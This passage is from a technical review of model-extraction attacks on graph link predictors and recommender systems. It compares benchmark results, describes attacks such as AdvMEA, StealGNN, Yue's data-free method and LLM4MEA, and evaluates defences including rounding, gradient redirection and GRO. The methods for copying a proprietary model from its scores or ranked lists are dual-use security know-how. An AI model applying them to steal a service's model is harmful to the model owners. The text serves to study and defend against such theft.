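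| Defence | Best attack | Fidelity | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AdvMEA | 97.9% | 93% |
| Light noise | MEA0 | 96.1% | 87% |
| Heavy noise | MEA0 | 94.2% | 80% |
| Two-bit rounding | CEGA | 87.8% | 58% |
| Gradient redirection | MEA2 | 94.3% | 80% |

Rounding also does better by this standard, but how much it worsens the service for honest customers is unknown because Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy for the defended link predictor. On node classification, the same defence reduced the Cora victim's accuracy from about 79% to 73.3%. Rounding would also make it harder for a service to rank candidates, since a hundred products can't be fully ordered with only four possible scores.

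### Gradient redirection and a contradiction in the paper

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth designed the gradient redirection defence for image classifiers in 2022. The model's owner uses a stand-in for the attacker's model to calculate how each possible answer would change the attacker's weights during training. The owner then alters the answers, within a set limit, so that training pushes the weights in a direction the owner chooses. A link predictor returns only one score per pair, which the defence can only move up or down, whereas an image classifier with 100 categories has many probabilities to adjust.

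In Zhao and colleagues' table, gradient redirection cut fidelity from 95.3% to 70.9% for MEA0, from 94.8% to 71.9% for MEA1, and from 94.4% to 28.9% for DFEA III. Heavy noise also lowered MEA2's fidelity by slightly more than five points. These results contradict their statement that all the defences except rounding left fidelity within five points of the undefended result in every case. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they conclude that rounding and query-detection defences are the ones that matter, which fits the table better because they count gradient redirection as query detection.

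Under gradient redirection, MEA0, MEA1, MEA3, MEA5 and CEGA all scored within one point of 71.1%, which suggests that these surrogates predicted "no edge" for nearly every pair. MEA3 was already close to that without the defense. DFEA III apparently did the opposite and predicted an edge for nearly every pair. But MEA2, DFEA I and DFEA II lost less than two points each, so an attacker who tried several methods would have found one that worked.

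The damage to MEA0 on link prediction is hard to explain from the node results. On Citeseer, MEA0 reached 91.6% fidelity both against a node classifier protected by gradient redirection and against one that returned only its top label. Redirection seems not to have changed the labels in that test, and MEA0 seems to have learned only from them. On link prediction, it lost 24 points. Either the defence changed labels in the link test, or the link version of MEA0 learns from scores.

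### How did node attacks become pair attacks?

Zhao and colleagues say only that they adapted the same protocol to link prediction. The documentation for PyGIP, the library that includes the benchmark's attacks, describes MEA0 as an attack on nodes. It samples some nodes to query, fills in features for the nodes around them and trains a GCN on the resulting subgraph. CEGA in PyGIP also takes a fraction of the nodes as its budget, and PyGIP's AdvMEA code reads node labels. None of this specifies which pairs of nodes an attacker should query, how many of them should be edges, or whether the attacker's graph already contains those edges.

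These choices may matter more than the attacks themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested seven defences for node classifiers on Citeseer, and MEA3, MEA4 and MEA5 had identical fidelity under each one. On link prediction with no defence, the same three attacks reached 73.1%, 85.3% and 93.8%, so something in the conversion to pairs must have caused the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the relative ordering of attacks carries over from nodes to pairs. I don't think their figures support that.

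Averaged over seven graphs and five budgets, AdvMEA is the best attack on the link predictor but the second worst on node classification. MEA1 is fourth best on the link predictor and the worst on node classification. Across all eleven attacks, the correlation between the rankings on the two tasks is about −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

The budget is just as unclear. Zhao and colleagues describe budgets as fractions of the test set, but their node experiments use fractions of the whole graph, where 0.02 on Cora means 54 of its 2,708 papers. If 0.25 means a quarter of the papers, and the victim scores every pair among them, the attacker gets 228,826 answers. If it means a quarter of the test pairs, and the test set is like Kipf and Welling's, the attacker gets about 260. The attack is a much more serious threat if it needs only 260 answers.

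The link prediction test also used only one query budget, so its results don't show how quickly a surrogate improves with more queries or whether a query limit would help. On node classification, where the budget varied, MEA0's fidelity on Cora rose from 68.5% with 54 queried nodes to 87.5% with 2,031.

The 94% figures for the data-free attacks are useful because Zhuang and colleagues reported no fidelity for link prediction. They don't confirm the earlier results, though, because the benchmark's versions of StealGNN differ from the originals.

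### What one small graph can support

The three random seeds add less evidence than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues report standard deviations at or near zero and attribute them to Cora's fixed split of edges and non-edges. But different random starting weights should still produce slightly different models on a fixed split. On node classification, where Cora's split is also fixed, MEA0's fidelity varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The link prediction runs may have shared a victim model or starting weights, in which case they are little more than one run.

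The number of test pairs also limits precision. With about 1,056 pairs, as in a test set like Kipf and Welling's, a fidelity of 95% has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points. The gaps between MEA0, MEA1, MEA2 and the data-free attacks are too small to rank them with confidence.

Other graphs could give quite different results. In the node tests at the same budget setting, the strongest attacks using real data reached at least 93% fidelity on a graph of Amazon products but only 77% on one built from Wikipedia text. The copy's architecture can matter too. On another product graph, a GCN copy of a GCN victim reached 76% fidelity and a GraphSAGE copy only 46%. A thief who doesn't know the victim's architecture might do worse than the attacks in the link tests.

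Several attacks, including some that started without any real data, reproduced most of one small link predictor's "edge" decisions. It is unclear how much of this came from the victim's answers, because this test, like StealGNN's, did not include a baseline surrogate built without querying the victim.

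## Evidence from recommender systems and distillation

Research on recommender systems has compared model copies made with and without queries, a comparison missing from the direct tests on link predictors. It also covers victim models that return ranked lists instead of scores.

### Recommendation as link prediction

A shop's purchase records form a graph that links customers to products, and each recommendation predicts a missing edge. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the most common design, which gives every customer and product a vector and scores a pair by the dot product, much as Kipf and Welling's decoder does. The system then sorts the products a customer hasn't bought by score and shows the highest-scoring ones. Services generally return only the order, because customers don't need the scores.

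### Copying a recommender from its lists

Yue, He and colleagues (2021) appear to have been the first to extract a recommender, in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*. Their victim models were three sequential recommenders, which predict the next item from a person's ordered history of items. The three were NARM, which uses a recurrent network, and SASRec and BERT4Rec, which use transformers. The victim returns its top 100 items, and the attacker has none of its training data.

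The attacker therefore has to invent the histories. One method is to string random items together. A better one is to submit a single random item, pick an item from the returned list, add it to the history and submit the longer history. The result resembles a real history because the victim model learned from real people's histories which items tend to follow which.

The surrogate then learns from the lists through a ranking loss. Let *s*ᵢ be the surrogate's score for the item in place *i* of the victim's list, and *n*ᵢ its score for an item drawn at random:

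loss = average of max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + a) over neighbouring places + average of max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + b) over all places

The first part penalises the surrogate unless it scores each listed item at least *a* higher than the next. The second penalises it unless it scores each listed item at least *b* higher than a random item.

Suppose the victim returns films A, B and C, in that order, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. The surrogate scores them at 2.0, 2.3 and 0.9, and scores three random films at 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6. A should score above B but is 0.3 below it, which gives a loss of 0.8. B is above C by more than *a*, so that pair's loss is zero. The first part therefore averages 0.4. In the second part, A and B exceed their random films by more than *b*, but C exceeds its random film by only 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.7 and an average of 0.23. The total loss is 0.63. Training would move A above B and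 raise C. At scores of 2.7, 2.2 and 1.7, with the random films unchanged, the loss is zero.

The surrogate can't learn the victim's exact scores from a ranked list alone. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 produce the same list as scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40.

Yue and colleagues measured agreement, the share of the victim's top ten that also appears in the copy's top ten. They used film ratings from MovieLens, games from the online store Steam and beauty products from Amazon. With 5,000 generated histories and a copy that shared the victim's architecture, agreement averaged 57%, compared with 45% for random histories. It ranged from 75% for NARM on MovieLens to 29% for BERT4Rec on the Amazon beauty data.

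Again, similar accuracy did not imply high fidelity. A copy of BERT4Rec trained on random MovieLens histories ranked the film a person watched next among the top ten of 101 candidates 79.4% of the time, against 80.6% for the victim. Yet the two models' top tens had less than half of their films in common.

The query budget understates how much data the attack collects, because one history counts as one query but the attack records a new list after every item. The generated histories contain 200 items on MovieLens, so 5,000 of them produce about a million lists. The real dataset has about a million ratings, so the attacker simulates roughly as much activity as the victim model was trained on.

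Yue and colleagues also tested whether a copy is good enough for planning an attack. They used it to choose items that, when added to a user's history, would make the victim model recommend a particular product. For NARM on MovieLens, this worked 94.8% as well as choosing the items with the victim's own weights. On Steam and Beauty, it worked 66.2% and 55.6% as well.

### Better histories and assumed values

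Later attacks mostly improved the generated histories. *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) gives the attacker up to 10% of the victim's raw data. The attacker uses this data only to learn how real people choose from a list and when they ignore it and pick something else. The surrogate still trains on generated histories and the victim's top-100 lists.

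With 5,000 queries, average agreement rose from 57% to 64%. It rose by about 24 points for each of two victim models on the Beauty dataset, and by at most seven points for the other seven models. When used without the real data, a new loss term that corrects misplaced items added less than two points for eight of the nine models, so most of the gain came from better histories.

*Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to generate the histories. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind GraphIP-Bench) uses a language model, which reads the product titles, summarises the invented customer's tastes and picks items that fit them. The model tends to pick items near the top of a list, so the attack shuffles each list before giving it to the model. The attack also adds random histories to cover products that the victim rarely recommends.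 Generating the data for an attack on the NARM recommender with the Beauty dataset cost $7.69.

Across Beauty, Steam and a dataset of video games sold on Amazon, this attack averaged 70% agreement, compared with 71% for a surrogate trained on a sample of the victim's own data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, instead changed the loss used to train the surrogate. With a ranking loss, the surrogate learns that one item ranks above another, but not by how much. Their method gives each position in the list a value that shrinks by a constant factor from one position to the next, then converts the values into proportions. The surrogate learns to match these proportions as well as the order.

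The paper gives example weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a list of A, B and C. With the settings from its experiments (a factor of 0.97 and a temperature of 0.5), its formula gives much flatter weights of about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. Both sets of weights come from an assumption about how people read lists. The method doesn't recover the hidden scores, because a victim with scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 would give the surrogate the same targets as one with scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40.

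The method improved the copies, raising average agreement from 57% to 63% on the three datasets that Yue and colleagues used. Agreement was lower with a factor of 0.7, which makes the values of all items after about the tenth nearly equal. The method may therefore help mainly by emphasising the order of the whole list.

All four studies below attacked the same three architectures on Steam and Beauty. The table averages agreement over those six victims.

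| Study | Random histories | Histories generated by Yue's method | The study's own improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 41% | 53% | – |
| Zhang and Liu | 41% | 52% | 62% |
| Zhao and colleagues (LLM4MEA) | 66% | 57% | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 53% | 59% |

Random histories did better in the LLM4MEA experiments than the improved methods did in the other studies. The gap is widest for BERT4Rec on Beauty, where random histories gave 4% agreement in the first study, 5% in the second and 70% in the LLM4MEA study. The LLM4MEA paper doesn't explain the difference, so LLM4MEA's advantage over its own baselines is more informative than its lead over the results from the other studies.

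These victims are sequence models, so they don't pass messages along a graph. Each query contains a history of items rather than a pair of nodes. The closest counterpart in link prediction is a service that lets the attacker add a new node and choose its edges, since a history specifies which items an invented customer is linked to. The experiments show that ranked lists alone can be enough to build a partial copy, but not how well the same methods would work on a GNN.

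### How much the queries add

Zhu and colleagues attacked recommenders that are closer to ordinary link predictors. The target models (BPR, NCF and LMF) learn a vector for each customer and product. The attacker names a customer and receives that customer's list of recommended products.

The victim model trained on half of each dataset. The other half covered different customers but the same products, as a competitor's records might. The attacker had that half and 10% of the victim's half. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy on the attacker's data alone and another that also learned from the victim's recommendation lists. The table shows how closely the copies agreed with the victim, first without queries and then with them.

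| Dataset | BPR | NCF | LMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 63% → 65% | 44% → 44% | 53% → 56% |
| Ta-feng (groceries) | 51% → 51% | 65% → 77% | 55% → 80% |
| Steam (games) | 90% → 95% | 89% → 98% | 68% → 96% |

Querying the target recommender raised agreement by nine percentage points on average, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to 27 points. On Steam, the attacker could match 89% of NCF's recommendations without querying it. One likely reason is that NCF recommended much the same popular games to everyone. Yue and colleagues' method also reached 87% agreement with NCF on Steam, though it reached only 5% with BPR and LMF on MovieLens.

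An attacker who already has similar data may therefore gain little from queries, and high agreement can be poor evidence of theft. In the data-free attacks on sequence models, however, nearly all the agreement must have come from the victim's answers. Without data or answers, an attacker could only guess, and two random top-ten lists from the 3,416 MovieLens films would share about 0.3% of their items.

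### Graph recommenders and knowledge graphs

Some recommenders, such as NGCF and the simpler LightGCN, pass messages between customers and products and score pairs by a dot product, which makes them link-prediction GNNs. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) use graph convolutions for the surrogate in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*. They argue that earlier attacks make unrealistic assumptions about the data an attacker can get, and that limits in the surrogate's architecture make it overfit the generated data. A graph-based surrogate can also copy other kinds of recommender, so using one doesn't show how easily an attacker could copy a graph-based victim. No published attack appears to target NGCF.

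No one seems to have published an extraction attack on a knowledge-graph completion model. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled edges, such as "this drug treats that disease", and a completion model predicts missing ones. The closest work, *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025), describes an attack on services that answer logical questions about a partly private graph. The attack reconstructed the structure of the private part with over 94% precision and 90% recall. Like link stealing, it steals data rather than copying the model.

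Xi argues that the way these services process queries rules out extraction by distillation. That claim seems too strong for simple questions such as "which diseases does this drug treat?" The answer is a ranked list, and attacks on recommender systems already train surrogate models on such lists.

### Distillation with the owner's help

In *Linkless Link Prediction via Relational Distillation*, Guo, Shiao and colleagues (2022) used knowledge distillation to make a faster link predictor. They had full access to the original model, a GraphSAGE model called the teacher. The copy, called the student, is a plain neural network that computes each node's embedding from its features. Because it doesn't take the graph as input, it was about 70 times faster than the teacher on the collaboration network ogbl-collab.

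A student trained to match the teacher's score for each pair, which is the obvious approach, may make small errors that ruin the ranking if it can't match the scores exactly. Suppose the teacher scores three candidates for one node at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A student that gives all three 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.007 but doesn't rank them at all. A student that gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has an error of 0.04 but ranks all three correctly.

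Guo and colleagues instead compare the teacher's and student's scores around one node at a time, called the anchor. For each anchor, they sample candidate nodes, some nearby and some from anywhere in the graph. One loss penalises the student for ranking the candidates differently from the teacher. It ignores candidates whose teacher scores are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise. A second loss converts each model's scores around the anchor into proportions and penalises mismatches between them, which teaches the student how large the gaps are. In the example, the second student has zero loss on both, since adding 0.2 to every score changes neither the order nor the proportions.

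The table gives the percentage of true edges that ranked in the top 20 against the negative pairs (top 50 for ogbl-collab). The last column shows the results of combining both losses with training on the true edges.

| Graph | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Matching scores | Matching embeddings | Matching around anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.4 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 78.8 |
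| Pubmed | 52.0 | 42.9 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 57.3 |
| Physics | 66.7 | 31.3 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Computers | 31.7 | 20.2 | 12.8 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
| ogbl-collab | 48.7 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 49.1 |

On five of the paper's eight graphs, matching individual scores produced a worse student than training without a teacher. Matching around anchors produced the best student on all eight, and that student beat the teacher on seven.

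The direct attacks on link predictors relied heavily on Cora. In the Cora row, a network trained on the graph's true edges, with no teacher and no message passing, did better than the GNN, so a surrogate's high accuracy on that graph is weak evidence that it learned much from a victim. Physics is a better test because a student without a teacher did very badly there.

An attacker usually lacks the true edges, so the most relevant results come from students that learned only from the teacher. On Pubmed, students trained with either of the two losses alone scored 53–55%, slightly above the teacher's 52%. In a second test, which included nodes that were absent during training, the same students scored only 39–41%, compared with 53% for the teacher and 38% for a student trained without a teacher. Adding the true edges to both losses raised the student's score to 53%. On a graph of computer scientists,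 students trained without the true edges stayed within about five points of the teacher even in this harder test.

These results suggest that a thief should query many candidates for the same node and train on their order. A service that returns ranked lists supplies this order, although a list doesn't reveal which adjacent candidates have nearly equal scores. But distillation can't measure how well a thief would do, because the model's owner can compute as many scores as the student needs and can use the real graph to choose them. A thief would need 2.4 million scores to cover even ten candidates for each node of ogbl-collab.

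Other differences favour the attacker, who doesn't need a fast model and could train a GNN that uses the graph. Distillation results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how well extraction can work. They also measure the student's accuracy rather than its agreement with the teacher, and a student that is more accurate than its teacher must disagree with it on some pairs.

### Defences that alter the list

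If a model returns lists, its owner can protect it by changing which items appear or their order. In *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Chen (2024) proposed GRO, which trains the model itself to produce misleading lists, whereas noise and rounding change scores that the model has already computed. (They are not the Zhang and Chen who designed SEAL.)

While training the victim, the owner also trains a student model on the victim's lists, as a thief would. The owner wants to find changes to a list that would increase the student's loss, but a list consists of discrete choices and has no gradient. GRO therefore represents the list as a table with a row for each place and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the item holds that place and 0 otherwise. The owner can then calculate how raising each entry would affect the student's loss. For each place,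 GRO finds the item that would increase the loss most and trains the victim to score it above the item now there. The victim's usual training loss keeps its recommendations useful.

Zhang and Chen tested GRO on BERT4Rec against Yue and colleagues' attack with 3,000 generated histories, and compared it with two simpler defences, shuffling the list of recommendations and reversing it. On two MovieLens datasets, GRO preserved the quality of the recommendations better than either alternative and produced the least accurate copies. On Steam, GRO reduced recommendation quality slightly more than shuffling or reversing did, but those two failed to protect the model, since the copies were about as accurate as the original or better.

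The ranking loss may explain why reordering fails. A surrogate that scores films A, B and C at 2.7, 2.2 and 1.7 has zero loss on the list A, B, C. If the owner reverses the list, the part of the loss that depends on order rises to 1, but the part that compares listed films with random ones stays at zero because the same three films still score higher. A thief can therefore still learn which items the victim prefers. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, reversal protected the model against attacks using 1,000 histories but not 5,000.

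Training takes longer with GRO, and the best weight for its extra loss ranged from 0.001 on Steam to 1 on the larger MovieLens dataset, so each owner would have to tune it. The experiments measure how well the copies recommend, but not how often their recommendations match the victim's.

Zhu and colleagues replaced 5 to 25 of the 50 items in each list with randomly chosen popular ones. Agreement fell as they replaced more items, but the recommendations also got worse. Agreement fell even for copies made without queries, which the altered lists couldn't affect. Some of the apparent protection therefore came from making the victim's lists less predictable. If half of each list is random, even a perfect copy of the original model will match only a little more than half of it.

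In the LLM4MEA experiments, replacing 10% of each list with random products reduced the language-model attack's agreement with the NARM model on the Beauty dataset from 64% to 45%. Agreement for Yue and colleagues' attack stayed at 32%. Zhao and colleagues call the effect on users slight but give no figure. If the service chose new replacements each time, a thief could repeat a query and keep only the products that appeared twice, since a random product from a catalogue of 54,542 would rarely recur. GRO has no such random step for repeated queries to filter out, but neither the LLM4MEA paper nor Zhang and Liu tested their improved histories against it.
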